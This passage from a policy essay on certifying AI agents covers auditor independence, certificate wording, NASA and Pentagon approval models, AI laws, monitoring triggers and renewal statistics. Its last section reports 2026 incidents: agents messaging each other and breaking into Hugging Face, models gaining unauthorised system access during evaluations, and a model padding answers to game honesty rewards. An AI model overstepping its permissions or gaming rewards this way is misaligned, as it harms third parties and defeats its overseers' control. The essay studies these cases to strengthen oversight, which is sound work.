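A developer that chooses and pays its own assessor can look for a lenient one, and an assessor that hopes for more work has a reason to avoid harsh findings. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they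 examine. For example, developers could pay into a common fund, and a public body could choose the assessor for each case.

Many of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that could benefit from a larger market for audits. They include staff of Apollo, METR and Transluce, three of the four organisations that OpenAI chose. The recommendations therefore deserve careful examination, though the same people know first-hand what companies refuse to show.

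The Nimrod case suggests that changing who pays is not enough. QinetiQ was advising the ministry rather than the manufacturer, but it still supported signing off work it had not properly checked. Brundage and colleagues therefore also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees the auditors of public companies. It would be a non-profit with government-approved standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for poor work.

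## Drafting and signing the certificate

After reviewers finish with a safety case, someone has to write down their conclusions and sign them. The case for the hypothetical office agent may run to hundreds of pages and end with a list of doubts that nobody could resolve. The certificate will probably fill two or three pages, and most customers, journalists and judges will read nothing else. If the signatory leaves out the doubts, the certificate can mislead these readers even if every sentence in it is true.

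### What the certificate should contain

The certificate opens with the claim, in the words the certifier fixed before testing. Even a small change in wording can alter the result. If "unauthorised action" became "malicious action", an agent that deleted an archive by mistake would no longer have failed. When the evidence supports only a weaker claim, the signatory can certify that claim, but should also record that the agent did not meet the original.

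The certificate should next state how many tests the testers ran, on which configuration and dates, and how many runs they discarded. Signatories rarely check all of this evidence themselves, so they should separate what they examined from what others told them. The certificate should give the upper bound or margin beside the evidence, in units readers can picture. For example, if a system handles 10 million requests a day, the certificate should express a failure rate of 3 in a million, which few people can judge, as 30 failures a day, which most can.

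The signatory then lists what remains unknown. A list alone doesn't help customers much, so for each doubt the signatory should also estimate how much higher the failure rate would be if the doubt proved correct.

The certificate should have a section for dissenting views, preferably in the dissenter's own words and with the signatory's reply. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. With a written record of dissent, an executive would have had to answer those employees before signing, though not to agree with them.

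The conditions of use should be specific enough to check. In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former chief AI officer of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency argues for accrediting models for particular uses rather than with a blanket "safe for government" seal. For the office agent, "no access to payments" is a good condition because engineers can enforce it, while "customers must use the agent responsibly" is a poor one because it mainly lets the developer shift blame to customers.

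The certificate needs an expiry date and the names of the people who may withdraw it. At least one of them should be someone other than the signatory, because the signatory would have to admit a mistake to withdraw it.

### How NASA certifies a flight

NASA's *Crew Transportation System Certification of Flight Readiness Plan* (2021) covers privately built spacecraft that carry the agency's astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA certifies the design before its first crewed flight, then certifies flight readiness for every mission. The second certificate covers whether the company built and tested that mission's spacecraft within approved limits, whether the mission stays within the design's certified capabilities, and whether the staff have the right training.

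The company's manager signs first, stating that the system meets NASA's requirements and that the company and NASA have resolved every anomaly affecting certification. Eleven NASA offices and technical authorities then concur, and the manager of the Commercial Crew Program signs for the programme. At the top level, the directors of three NASA centres, the chief engineer, the chief safety officer and the chief medical officer also sign their concurrence. The Associate Administrator for Space Operations signs last, with a statement that includes the words "I authorize NASA Crew to fly".

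Most of these people vouch only for their own field. The chief medical officer, for example, signs for health requirements but not for the engines. They confirm that specialists have described the remaining risk properly and consider it reasonable, but the Associate Administrator authorises the flight in light of that risk. The office that represents the astronauts also has to agree, so the people in danger have a say. An AI company could copy most of this fairly easily, with its head of evaluations signing for the tests and its head of security for the access limits. It would be harder to find someone to represent the strangers whose data an agent might expose.

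If a NASA office cannot fully endorse a statement, it files an exception that describes the problem, the risk to the flight and the expected completion date for the unfinished work. An exception normally applies to one mission, and the chair of the review board must approve its closure, including any acceptance of risk, before the flight.

Anyone in the programme, however junior, can agree with the decision, disagree but support it, or raise a formal dissent. If someone formally dissents, the chair must refer the decision to more senior management. The chair and a representative of the dissenter's organisation jointly present the facts they agree on and their opposing positions. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can appeal as far as the NASA Administrator. If the flight goes ahead anyway, NASA records the dissent against the specific statement it concerns.

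At the end of each review, the chair asks every board member for a recommendation. Members are also supposed to comment on matters outside their own field, using their general engineering experience. The chair considers the answers but makes the final decision.

NASA also keeps a log that links each endorsement to the tasks behind it, the people responsible and the location of the data. It stores the signed statements, the minutes and an audio recording of the meeting. If a flight went wrong, investigators could find out what each signatory knew.

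When NASA reviews the return journey separately, officials sign new statements that take account of problems during the flight. The approval to launch Boeing's Starliner in 2024 did not commit anyone to approving its return with its crew. After thrusters failed and helium leaked, NASA brought the capsule home empty and left its two astronauts on the station.

NASA's wording has two weaknesses that an AI certificate should avoid. The Associate Administrator certifies that the mission is ready "as briefed", so the statement is only as reliable as the briefing. It also gives no failure probability, so a reader learns that experts found the risk reasonable but not whether they thought it was one in a hundred or one in a thousand.

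The scale is also very different. NASA says that human-rating, its separate approval of a design for carrying people, covers only "carefully managed missions" whose risks it has evaluated. A board can meet before every flight but not before each of the office agent's 10 million daily tasks. The closest equivalent is a review of every new version of the agent and every significant change in how it is used.

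### How a federal official accepts the risk of a computer system

Under the Risk Management Framework, which NIST last revised in 2018, a single senior official, called the authorising official, decides whether a US government agency's computer system may operate and signs the decision. The official first receives the security and privacy plans, the assessors' reports and a schedule for correcting known weaknesses. In the decision document, the official grants or refuses permission, sets conditions, and gives an end date or a timetable for review.

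Staff can prepare all of this, but only the authorising official can accept the risk and sign. The role must go to a government employee, so a contractor cannot approve its own product. The official takes responsibility for risks to the agency, individuals, other organisations and the country.

This arrangement makes clear who decided. It also lets the official approve a system with known weaknesses on condition that engineers fix them by a certain date. But outsiders may take "authorised" to mean "secure", and an official under pressure to modernise an office may accept risks that fall mostly on the public, who have no say in the decision.

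A benefits agency that wanted to use the office agent would need its own official's approval as well as the developer's certificate, because the developer knows nothing about the agency's backups, staff or duties to the public.

### How the Pentagon approves an autonomous weapon

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires senior officials to approve certain weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves. Before formal development, a weapon needs approval from the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the military fields it, the Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman must approve it again, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment must also approve it.

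Two approvals are useful because the first comes when a refusal would still waste little money. By the time a weapon is ready, the department may have spent billions on it. AI models present the same problem, because training is expensive and executives have usually promised a release date by the time it ends. OpenAI's rule that developers should document safety before continuing a frontier training run serves a similar purpose.

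The directive also requires a new review of a modified weapon if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures have changed so much that the original approval no longer covers it. Countermeasures are especially relevant to AI agents. If attackers invent a new way of hiding instructions in web pages, an agent's certificate may be out of date even though its code has not changed.

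According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the directive also requires training and doctrine that help operators and commanders understand what a weapon system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions. An AI developer could meet a similar condition by showing customers the limits in the certificate before they switch the agent on.

The directive does not set a maximum failure rate. It calls for "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected and is robust enough to minimise failures. It also makes the research under secretary responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Three officials could therefore approve a weapon with quite different failure rates in mind.

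The directive also has large exemptions. Some defensive weapons that a human supervises, such as those that intercept incoming missiles, do not need the senior review, and the directive does not cover cyber capabilities or unarmed vehicles at all. An AI agent that broke into computer networks, as GPT-6 Astra did in simulations, would not need these approvals.

In 2023, Breaking Defense quoted a Pentagon statement implying that no weapon had yet needed to go through the senior review. Either none had met the criteria for review or some had received waivers, which the Deputy Secretary of Defense can grant for urgent military needs. Congress has since passed a provision on the notification of waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. Outsiders have seen so little of the process in use that it is hard to tell how well it works.

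The details above come from the 2023 version of the directive, which may have changed since. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum on 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that.

### Choosing the signatories

NASA collects many signatures, a federal agency needs one for a computer system, and the Pentagon needs three for an autonomous weapon. When many people sign the same sentence, each may assume that the others checked it, but a certificate with only one signer depends on that person's knowledge and nerve. For the office agent, it is probably best to have one person approve the release and a few specialists each sign a narrower statement about their own work, so that a refusal by any of them would be visible.

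The approver must be senior enough to delay a profitable product and close enough to the evidence to understand it. These requirements conflict. A chief executive can stop a release but may have only an hour to read the case, while the head of evaluations knows every test but may have no power over the launch. The chief executive is usually the better choice, as long as the specialists' statements are attached and the chief executive can explain the main doubts without their help. If a junior employee signs, the company can make that person take the blame when something goes wrong.

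A company must also decide whether the statement should be sworn. US law allows written declarations under penalty of perjury, and knowingly making a materially false statement to the federal government can be a crime even without an oath. Both rules punish lies rather than honest mistakes. An oath therefore adds little to a prediction such as "the agent will fail no more than once a year", which the signatory may sincerely believe. It is more useful for facts the signatory can know, such as "I have seen the log of discarded runs".

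Publishing a detailed certificate could show attackers where the agent is weak, but the public can't judge a secret one. The nuclear laboratory directors' letters are secret, but an AI developer has less to keep secret. The developer could publish the claim, upper bound, doubts, dissents and conditions, and put the details of successful attacks in a confidential annex for the assessor and regulators.

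### What current laws require

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a signed certificate. The provider of a high-risk system must draw up a declaration of conformity and keep it available to national authorities for ten years. The declaration identifies the system, states that it complies with the Act, and lists any standards and outside assessment body the provider relied on. It also includes the signer's name and position and states on whose behalf they signed.

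The declaration states that the system complies, but the Act does not require it to include a failure rate, an account of what remains unknown or any dissenting view. The Act requires a declaration only for certain uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The office agent would not normally need one, but a version for sorting job applications would.

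These rules are not yet in force. They were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028.

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 on the US government's own use of AI. The memorandum applies stricter rules to "high-impact" AI, which includes systems whose output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must complete an impact assessment that includes an internal review by someone independent of the system's development and records the acceptance of the risk. The agency's chief AI officer can waive some requirements but must give written reasons. As with ordinary computer systems, the agency that uses the AI is responsible for it, rather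 than the company that made it.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required the developer of a very large model to send the state's attorney general an annual statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The statement would have included an assessment of the risk that critical harm could occur even if the company followed its safety protocol, and a description of how the signing officer had checked compliance, including what material that officer had read. The bill would separately have required annual independent audits.

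The statement would have been better than the EU's in one respect, because the officer would have had to discuss how the safeguards might fall short. But it would still have concerned compliance with the law, so an officer could have signed it without giving an upper bound on failures. Legislators had also removed the threat of perjury charges that was in an earlier draft.

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, relies on published reports. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework (quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). It must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. SB 53 doesn't require an executive to sign for the model's safety or an independent auditor to check it. It does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic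 risk, except those made in good faith. This prohibition gives a company some reason to word its reports carefully.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. A company could comply fully with these reporting duties without telling the public who approved the model.

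### What companies have promised

METR compared the safety policies of 12 AI developers in December 2025. All 12 included some form of accountability, such as oversight by a board or a third party, and nine set conditions for halting a planned deployment. These conditions are less useful if nobody outside the company knows who has to apply them.

Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises whether the safeguards are sufficient. The company's leadership makes the decision and can approve a release against the group's advice. A committee of the board can overrule leadership.

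The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is less specific about who approves a release. When a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels, the company releases it only after a corporate governance body finds the safety case adequate. A group can bring more expertise to the decision, but outsiders do not learn who would be accountable for it.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy required the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of the policy, to decide together whether the safeguards were good enough for a release. The next version puts more emphasis on published risk reports and plans for future safety work. A report can give far more evidence than a signature, but if the company doesn't also say who accepted the risk, no specific person has to defend the decision.

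Executives signed a safety document, the White House accord, on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the signatories as President Trump, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

The six companies promised four layers of checks. Each company is to have internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, an internal team that tests those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them independently, and a committee of independent directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The controls should also prevent models from hacking into other systems, as models at three of the companies had recently done.

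By signing, the companies committed to a process but did not vouch for any particular model. An executive could keep every promise in the accord and still release a model without stating how often it might fail. National Law Review points out that the voluntary accord creates no penalties, supervising agency or government certification process, though Trump called it "morally binding".

National Law Review also notes that the accord does not specify who qualifies as an independent auditor, what the auditor must test or whether anyone will publish the results. It does not specify what the board committee must do if an auditor finds a serious problem, either. The companies agreed to keep meeting to develop standards, so they could still fill these gaps. For instance, they could have the internal team, the auditor and the board committee each sign a statement about every new model, since the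 accord already gives each of them a suitable role.

Company lawyers may resist signing anything so specific while the law on liability is unsettled. Duball reports that Anthropic told prospective investors it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", partly because it is unclear which laws apply to harm from chatbots. Plaintiffs could use the doubts stated in a certificate against the company, but the company could also use the certificate to show that it had described the risk honestly to its customers.

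### A model certificate for the office agent

The evidence for the invented agent does not support the original claim of one serious failure a year at 10 million tasks a day. The certifier could refuse the certificate or approve a smaller release that the evidence does support.

The tests suggest that the agent attempts serious harm in at most 1 in 100,000 tasks and that its filter misses at most 1 in 1,000 attempts. If the certifier gives the monitoring no credit, because nobody knows how often it fails together with the filter, the combined limit is:

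1/100,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 100 million tasks

To be 95 percent confident of the combined limit, the certifier needs 97.5 percent confidence in each part. That takes 23 percent more tests than before, or about 370,000 replayed tasks and 3,700 harmful actions, all without a failure. At a rate of one serious action in 100 million tasks, the agent would take about one a year if it handled 270,000 tasks a day, which is less than 3 percent of the planned volume.

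If the extra tests also turn out clean, the certificate could read as follows.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Decision | I approve version 1.0 of the agent for limited release, with its action filter and monitoring switched on. |
| Claim | On average, the agent commits no more than one serious unauthorised action in 100 million tasks. This means an action that nobody with authority permitted and that destroys or exposes someone's data or breaks into a computer system. |
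| Conditions of use | Office work for business customers, using email, documents and a web browser. No access to payments. No more than 270,000 tasks a day across all customers. |
| Evidence | The model attempted no such action in 370,000 replayed tasks. The filter blocked all 3,700 harmful actions that testers tried. The attached log lists every run, including those that testers discarded, with their reasons. |
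| Upper bound | If the tests resemble real use, I am 95 percent confident that the agent will cause no more than about one serious failure a year on average. |
| Claim not met | The developer originally sought approval for 10 million tasks a day. At that volume, the same evidence would allow about 37 serious failures a year. |
| What we do not know | The model may have recognised the replays. If it attempts harm ten times as often in real work, the bound rises to ten failures a year. If attackers learn to disguise every attempt so that the filter misses one in ten, it rises to about 100. |
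| Dissent | The head of evaluations would allow only 27,000 tasks a day, because the model may have recognised the replays. I chose the higher limit because each copy of the agent has access to only one customer's accounts. |
| Expiry | One year from today, or earlier if the developer changes the model, its safeguards or its tools. |
| Withdrawal | The chief executive, the head of safety and the outside assessor can each suspend this certificate without the others' agreement. |
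| Declaration | I have read the safety case, the assessor's report and the log of discarded runs. I know of no result that contradicts this certificate and does not appear in it. |
| Signature | Name, position (chief executive) and date. Statements by the heads of evaluations, safety and security are attached. |

Some readers will find the reply to the dissent weak, because limiting each copy to one customer's accounts does not help much if the agent breaks into someone else's computer system. But readers can make this objection only because the certificate includes the argument, and a customer with sensitive data might reasonably decide to wait.

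The declaration covers only what the chief executive has read and knows, so it is the part to make under penalty of perjury.

Suppose the developer had also run a million tests on the complete system, recording only whether the agent did serious harm, and had found none. Its marketing department might want to add this sentence:

> In one million tests, the agent did not take a single serious unauthorised action.

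The sentence is accurate, but many readers would conclude that the agent never takes such actions. An honest version would be longer:

> The agent took no serious unauthorised action in one million test tasks. If customers' work resembles those tests, we are 95 percent confident that the agent takes fewer than three such actions per million tasks. At the approved volume, that could still mean about 300 a year.

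The marketing department might then suggest "at least 99.9997 percent safe", which expresses the same upper bound as a percentage. That is still misleading, because hardly anyone would guess that it allows 300 serious failures a year. The million tests alone would not justify even the limited release. The lower figure in the certificate depends on the separate tests of the filter, and customers should be able to see that before relying on the figure.

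## Monitoring, renewing and withdrawing the certificate

The certificate for the hypothetical office agent allows 270,000 tasks a day, less than 3 percent of the volume its developer wanted. Any certificate granted under uncertainty should begin with limited use, because this caps the harm if the certifier was wrong. Limited use also provides evidence from real customers before the service grows, although that evidence builds up slowly when failures are rare.

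### What a clean month is worth

If the agent ran for 30 days at 1 percent of its planned traffic, it would complete 3 million tasks. If none of them ended in a serious failure, the failure rate could still be as high as one in a million by the rule of three, or about 3,650 serious failures a year at full traffic. Thirty days at full traffic without a serious failure would cover 300 million tasks and still leave room for up to about 36 a year.

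Both figures assume that someone notices every failure, and both double if half go unnoticed. Failures may also be noticed late. A customer, for example, may not miss a deleted archive until the tax office asks for it. If failures typically take two months to be noticed, a clean 30-day trial is almost worthless, so the developer should count a task as clean only after enough time has passed for someone to notice a failure.

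A limited release is much better at measuring near misses. The certificate assumes that the model attempts serious harm in at most 1 in 100,000 tasks, or about 2.7 times a day at the approved volume. The filter should block nearly all of these attempts. One doubt listed in the certificate was that the model had recognised its tests and attempts harm ten times as often in real work, or about 27 times a day. Even at the assumed limit, ten or more attempts would occur on only about one day in 2,000, so the developer could probably settle this doubt within a day or two.

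If a month of 8.1 million tasks passed without a blocked attempt, the calculation behind the certificate would support almost 6 million tasks a day. The developer should still expand in smaller steps, because the filter could be missing attempts and a larger service attracts more attackers.

### How safe use builds confidence

The bootstrapping that Bloomfield and Rushby describe has a precedent in aviation. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that flight tests might provide only about 1,000 flights before certification, while the Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million. It argues that regulators initially need confidence only in the few aircraft that will fly in the next six months and that, if none of them fails, regulators can then allow a larger fleet.

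Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, work out how fast such a fleet can safely grow. They use conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a prior belief and updates it as evidence arrives. A full prior needs a probability for every possible failure rate, which few assessors could justify. In the conservative version, assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic assumptions that fit those beliefs.

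In the simplest version, the assessor states only P, the probability that the system has no fault that could cause a serious failure. The worst case then gives this chance of getting through the next period without a failure:

R = [P + (1 − P) × s^(1 + k)] / [P + (1 − P) × s]

Here k is the length of the next period as a multiple of the past one, and s is the chance that a faulty system would have survived the past period. Nobody knows s, so the assessor uses the value that makes R lowest, which corresponds to a fault rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to appear soon. If P is 82 percent and the next period is as long as the last, that value is about 0.48 and R is 95 percent.

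The table applies figures from Bishop and colleagues to the agent after 3 million clean tasks. It shows how much further use the assessor could allow while staying 95 percent confident that no serious failure will occur.

| Prior belief that the agent has no such fault | Further tasks | Time at full traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 600,000 | 1.4 hours |
| 82 percent | 3 million | 7 hours |
| 92 percent | 15 million | 36 hours |
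| 95 percent | 300 million | 30 days |

For a period 100 times as long as the past one, the assessor must already be almost 95 percent confident before the first task, because the clean record adds very little confidence.

A growing fleet also uses up the allowance faster. With a prior belief of 92 percent, a year of clean use supports another five years if the fleet stays the same size, but only about 17 months if it grows steadily. Bishop and colleagues suggest using this calculation to control how fast a manufacturer adds vehicles.

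The method suits simple systems in controlled places, such as a truck in a mine whose emergency brake engineers can check thoroughly. Bishop and colleagues don't expect anyone to be very confident that a complex machine-learning system is free of faults, so they allow the assessor to start from confidence that the failure rate is very low but not zero. That works for a short initial period, but eventually the developer needs other evidence to justify a still lower rate. For the office agent, an assessor might reasonably be 92 percent sure that the payment system will reject its credentials, but nobody could justify that much confidence in the model itself.

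In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculated how an assessor's starting confidence changes the number of miles a driverless car must drive without a death to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. The usual figure is 275 million miles. An assessor who is already 90 percent confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million, while one who is only 10 percent confident of this needs 476 million.

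Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of autonomous vehicles, objects to the whole approach. In his talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), he argued that extending tests because nothing has gone wrong yet exposes other road users to undue risk, and that phased software updates have the same problem. He suggested basing confidence on the safety case instead of accident-free driving. His objection is strong when the prior belief is little more than optimism and when people who never agreed to the trial would bear most of the risk. For the office agent, the certifier could partly address this objection by approving each expansion only when the developer has resolved a specific doubt in the safety case, such as whether the model behaved differently in replays.

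### What an update does to the record

These calculations assume that the system stays the same. Zhao and colleagues also examined what happens when a manufacturer replaces a car's software after 69 million clean miles. The new version needs no further testing if the assessor is certain that it is no worse than the old one. It needs about 19 million more clean miles if the assessor is 99 percent confident of this, and about 170 million if the assessor is 80 percent confident.

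The last figure is more than twice what the original version needed. The assessor had strong independent reasons to trust the old version, but knows only that the new one is probably no worse. Extra clean miles in the old version can make the requirement for the new one stricter, because they make it more likely that the old version was unusually safe for reasons that may not apply to the new one.

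The same formulas apply to the office agent's certified limit of one failure in 100 million tasks. With an equally strong starting belief, the first version would need about 75 million clean tasks, or nine months at the approved volume. If the assessor is 99 percent sure that an update is no worse than that version, the update would need another 11 weeks of clean tasks. At 80 percent, it would need nearly two years, so a developer that releases a new model every few months would never finish.

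A change of customers has a milder effect. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that moves from winter to summer driving. The assessor is 90 percent sure that summer is no more dangerous. In this example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios provide about as much evidence as 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. Similarly, if an office agent has worked safely for accountants, the certifier should count that record as some evidence of safety at a law firm, but not in full.

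An agent can also change without a new model. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists prompts, memory, tools, workflows and the rules that route tasks between models as parts that can change. It warns that a change that improves performance on recent tasks may make the agent worse at older ones. *Ouroboros* (2026) describes a coding agent that can rewrite parts of its own software. In its design, switching the underlying model is an audited configuration change, because the switch can alter what the agent refuses to do while its interface looks the same.

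Some agents make such changes themselves. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that someone must check safety at each change and again when the agent reuses what it stored. The simplest rule for the office agent is to switch off any memory that carries over between tasks. If customers need that memory, the certifier should limit what it can contain and test the agent with memories that attackers have corrupted.

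### Approving changes in advance

Requiring a new certificate for every change would discourage developers from fixing problems. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has an alternative for medical devices that use AI. Under a law passed in 2022, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for the device. In its final guidance of December 2024, the FDA recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as each one passes the agreed tests. Other significant changes still need one.

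For the office agent, a plan could let the developer add rules that only block more actions. It could also allow a retrained filter if the filter blocks all 3,700 harmful actions from the original tests and 3,700 new ones. A new model, a new tool or an increase in how long the agent may work alone would require a new certificate.

The FDA's approach works best for a device with a narrow task, such as finding tumours in scans, where the manufacturer can measure each version against the same kind of labelled images. A new general-purpose model can differ from the old one in ways that no agreed test covers. A developer should therefore not be able to get a new model approved in advance, even by promising to repeat every test.

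### What to record and when to stop

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by US Defense Department staff, treats a system as assured only while work to keep it assured continues. It calls for revalidation at regular intervals or after particular events. The office agent's certificate should similarly lapse if the developer stops monitoring the agent.

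The value of monitoring depends on the quality of the logs. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines safety monitors that decide whether to let a car continue or to intervene. A log might record four errors in 50,000 decisions but not whether they were needless interventions, which would be a nuisance, or missed dangers, which could kill someone. Salako and Muhammad found that assessors who use such coarse records can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious.

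For every action the agent's filter evaluates, the developer should record the software version, the conditions, the filter's input and decision, and what the right decision would have been. The right decision is hard to establish when the filter blocks an action, because nobody sees what the action would have done. Engineers can replay the task in a simulation, but the answer then depends on how realistic the simulation is.

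Reading random transcripts is unlikely to find rare failures. If reviewers read 1,000 of the agent's 270,000 tasks each day, they would have a 1 in 270 chance of seeing a failure that happens once a year. They should use the sample to check whether the monitors miss suspicious behaviour. Every week, they should also run scripted attacks on a copy of the live system to check that the filter still blocks them.

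The developer and certifier should agree before release on what will trigger a review. For the office agent, the list might look like this:

| Event | Immediate response | Condition for returning to normal |
|---|---|---|
| A serious unauthorised action | Suspend the certificate | The developer explains the cause and the certifier issues a new certificate |
| Ten or more blocked attempts at serious harm in a day | Stop adding customers and review the attempts that day | The certifier confirms the attempt rate or lowers the volume |
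| The filter misses a scripted attack | Stop the affected kind of task | The repaired filter passes all its original tests and new ones |
| Monitoring or logging fails | Pause the agent automatically | Engineers restore it and exclude the gap from the clean record |
| A similar product causes serious harm | Search the agent's own logs for the same behaviour | The head of safety reports the result in writing |

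A serious failure in the agent's first 30 days would be some evidence that its true failure rate is higher than the certificate allows. It would not prove this, because even at the highest allowed rate the agent would have an 8 percent chance of such a failure in that time. But the developer needs to find the cause before the failure can repeat. Bishop and colleagues also treat a single early accident as enough to destroy confidence in a system that was supposed to have almost no accidents.

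Stopping the agent should be easier than restarting it. Any engineer on duty should be able to pause it without asking permission. Restarting should require written reasons and the agreement of all three people who can suspend the certificate.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a useful time limit for responding to alerts during the company's own training and evaluations. The most serious alerts go to its safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In that time, the office agent would complete about 5,600 tasks at its approved volume and more than 200,000 at full scale, so a larger release needs a faster response. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it monitors.

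A second person should re-examine a sample of the alerts that reviewers dismiss. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

The certifier should review near misses weekly and the whole safety case every three months, as well as before any increase in volume. The certificate should expire after a year unless the certifier makes a new decision to renew it. Even a year without failures at the approved volume would cover only about 99 million tasks, enough to support a limit of 1 in 33 million. That is three times weaker than the certified claim, so renewal would still rely on separate tests of the model and the filter. Testers should repeat the filter's tests with attack methods invented since the first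 certificate.

### What stopped AI systems in 2026

None of the AI systems that companies or governments halted in 2026 had a certificate with agreed triggers, and the decisions to halt them came about in very different ways.

OpenAI had early signs of the behaviour that led to the attack on Hugging Face in July. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unauthorised message between OpenAI's agents to 12 May. Later that month, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage in a shared system. Security staff fixed the system and allowed evaluations to resume, but those leading the response did not know about the messages or understand what they meant. The agents broke into Hugging Face a week after the outage.

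OpenAI began stopping the evaluations after a security alert on 19 July. The next day it connected them with the breach, which Hugging Face had made public on 16 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and found they had already been revoked. Ten weeks had passed since the first unauthorised message, and for most of that time a count of known incidents would have been zero.

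OpenAI had not run its reasoning monitors on these evaluations. It says its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour. Outside reviewers could not give a full account either. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May.

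Resuming evaluations in early July was as serious a mistake as the late detection. Staff had repaired the outage without finding out why the agents had caused it. The office agent's certificate would not have allowed them to restart on that basis. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence. The company made all of these decisions itself.

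OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during outside evaluations. It had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts from such evaluations, after they had finished. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned of misbehaviour this severe. A developer's own tests may miss a problem that has already caused an incident at another company, which is a good reason to include other companies' incidents among the triggers.

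Anthropic paused external cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments. The company told Axios it needed the time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its isolated test systems (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Most of the training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments stayed closed until someone could review them by hand.

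The company had acted on weaker evidence earlier in the year. In February, it discarded three days of training after a model began writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and padding its answers with disclaimers to earn rewards for honesty. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10 percent of the environments as faulty and required a new review of each one it repaired. These steps were less disruptive than withdrawing a product. Of the 2026 cases, they most resemble the change control described above, but they didn't prevent the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July.

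The Trump administration revoked public access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because of security fears, according to *What Should Be Done*, a commentary by a former White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI. He accepts that the fears were legitimate but complains that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company would have to show to get approval. He also argues that Anthropic needed large-scale use to improve the model's safeguards.

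His new job gave him an interest in easier releases, but his complaint about criteria is fair. Without a stated reason for a withdrawal, a developer can't know what to fix, and the public can't judge whether the government should lift it. Officials may have had intelligence they could not publish, but they could still have told Anthropic the conditions confidentially. By the end of August, Anthropic was again referring to customers using Fable 5.

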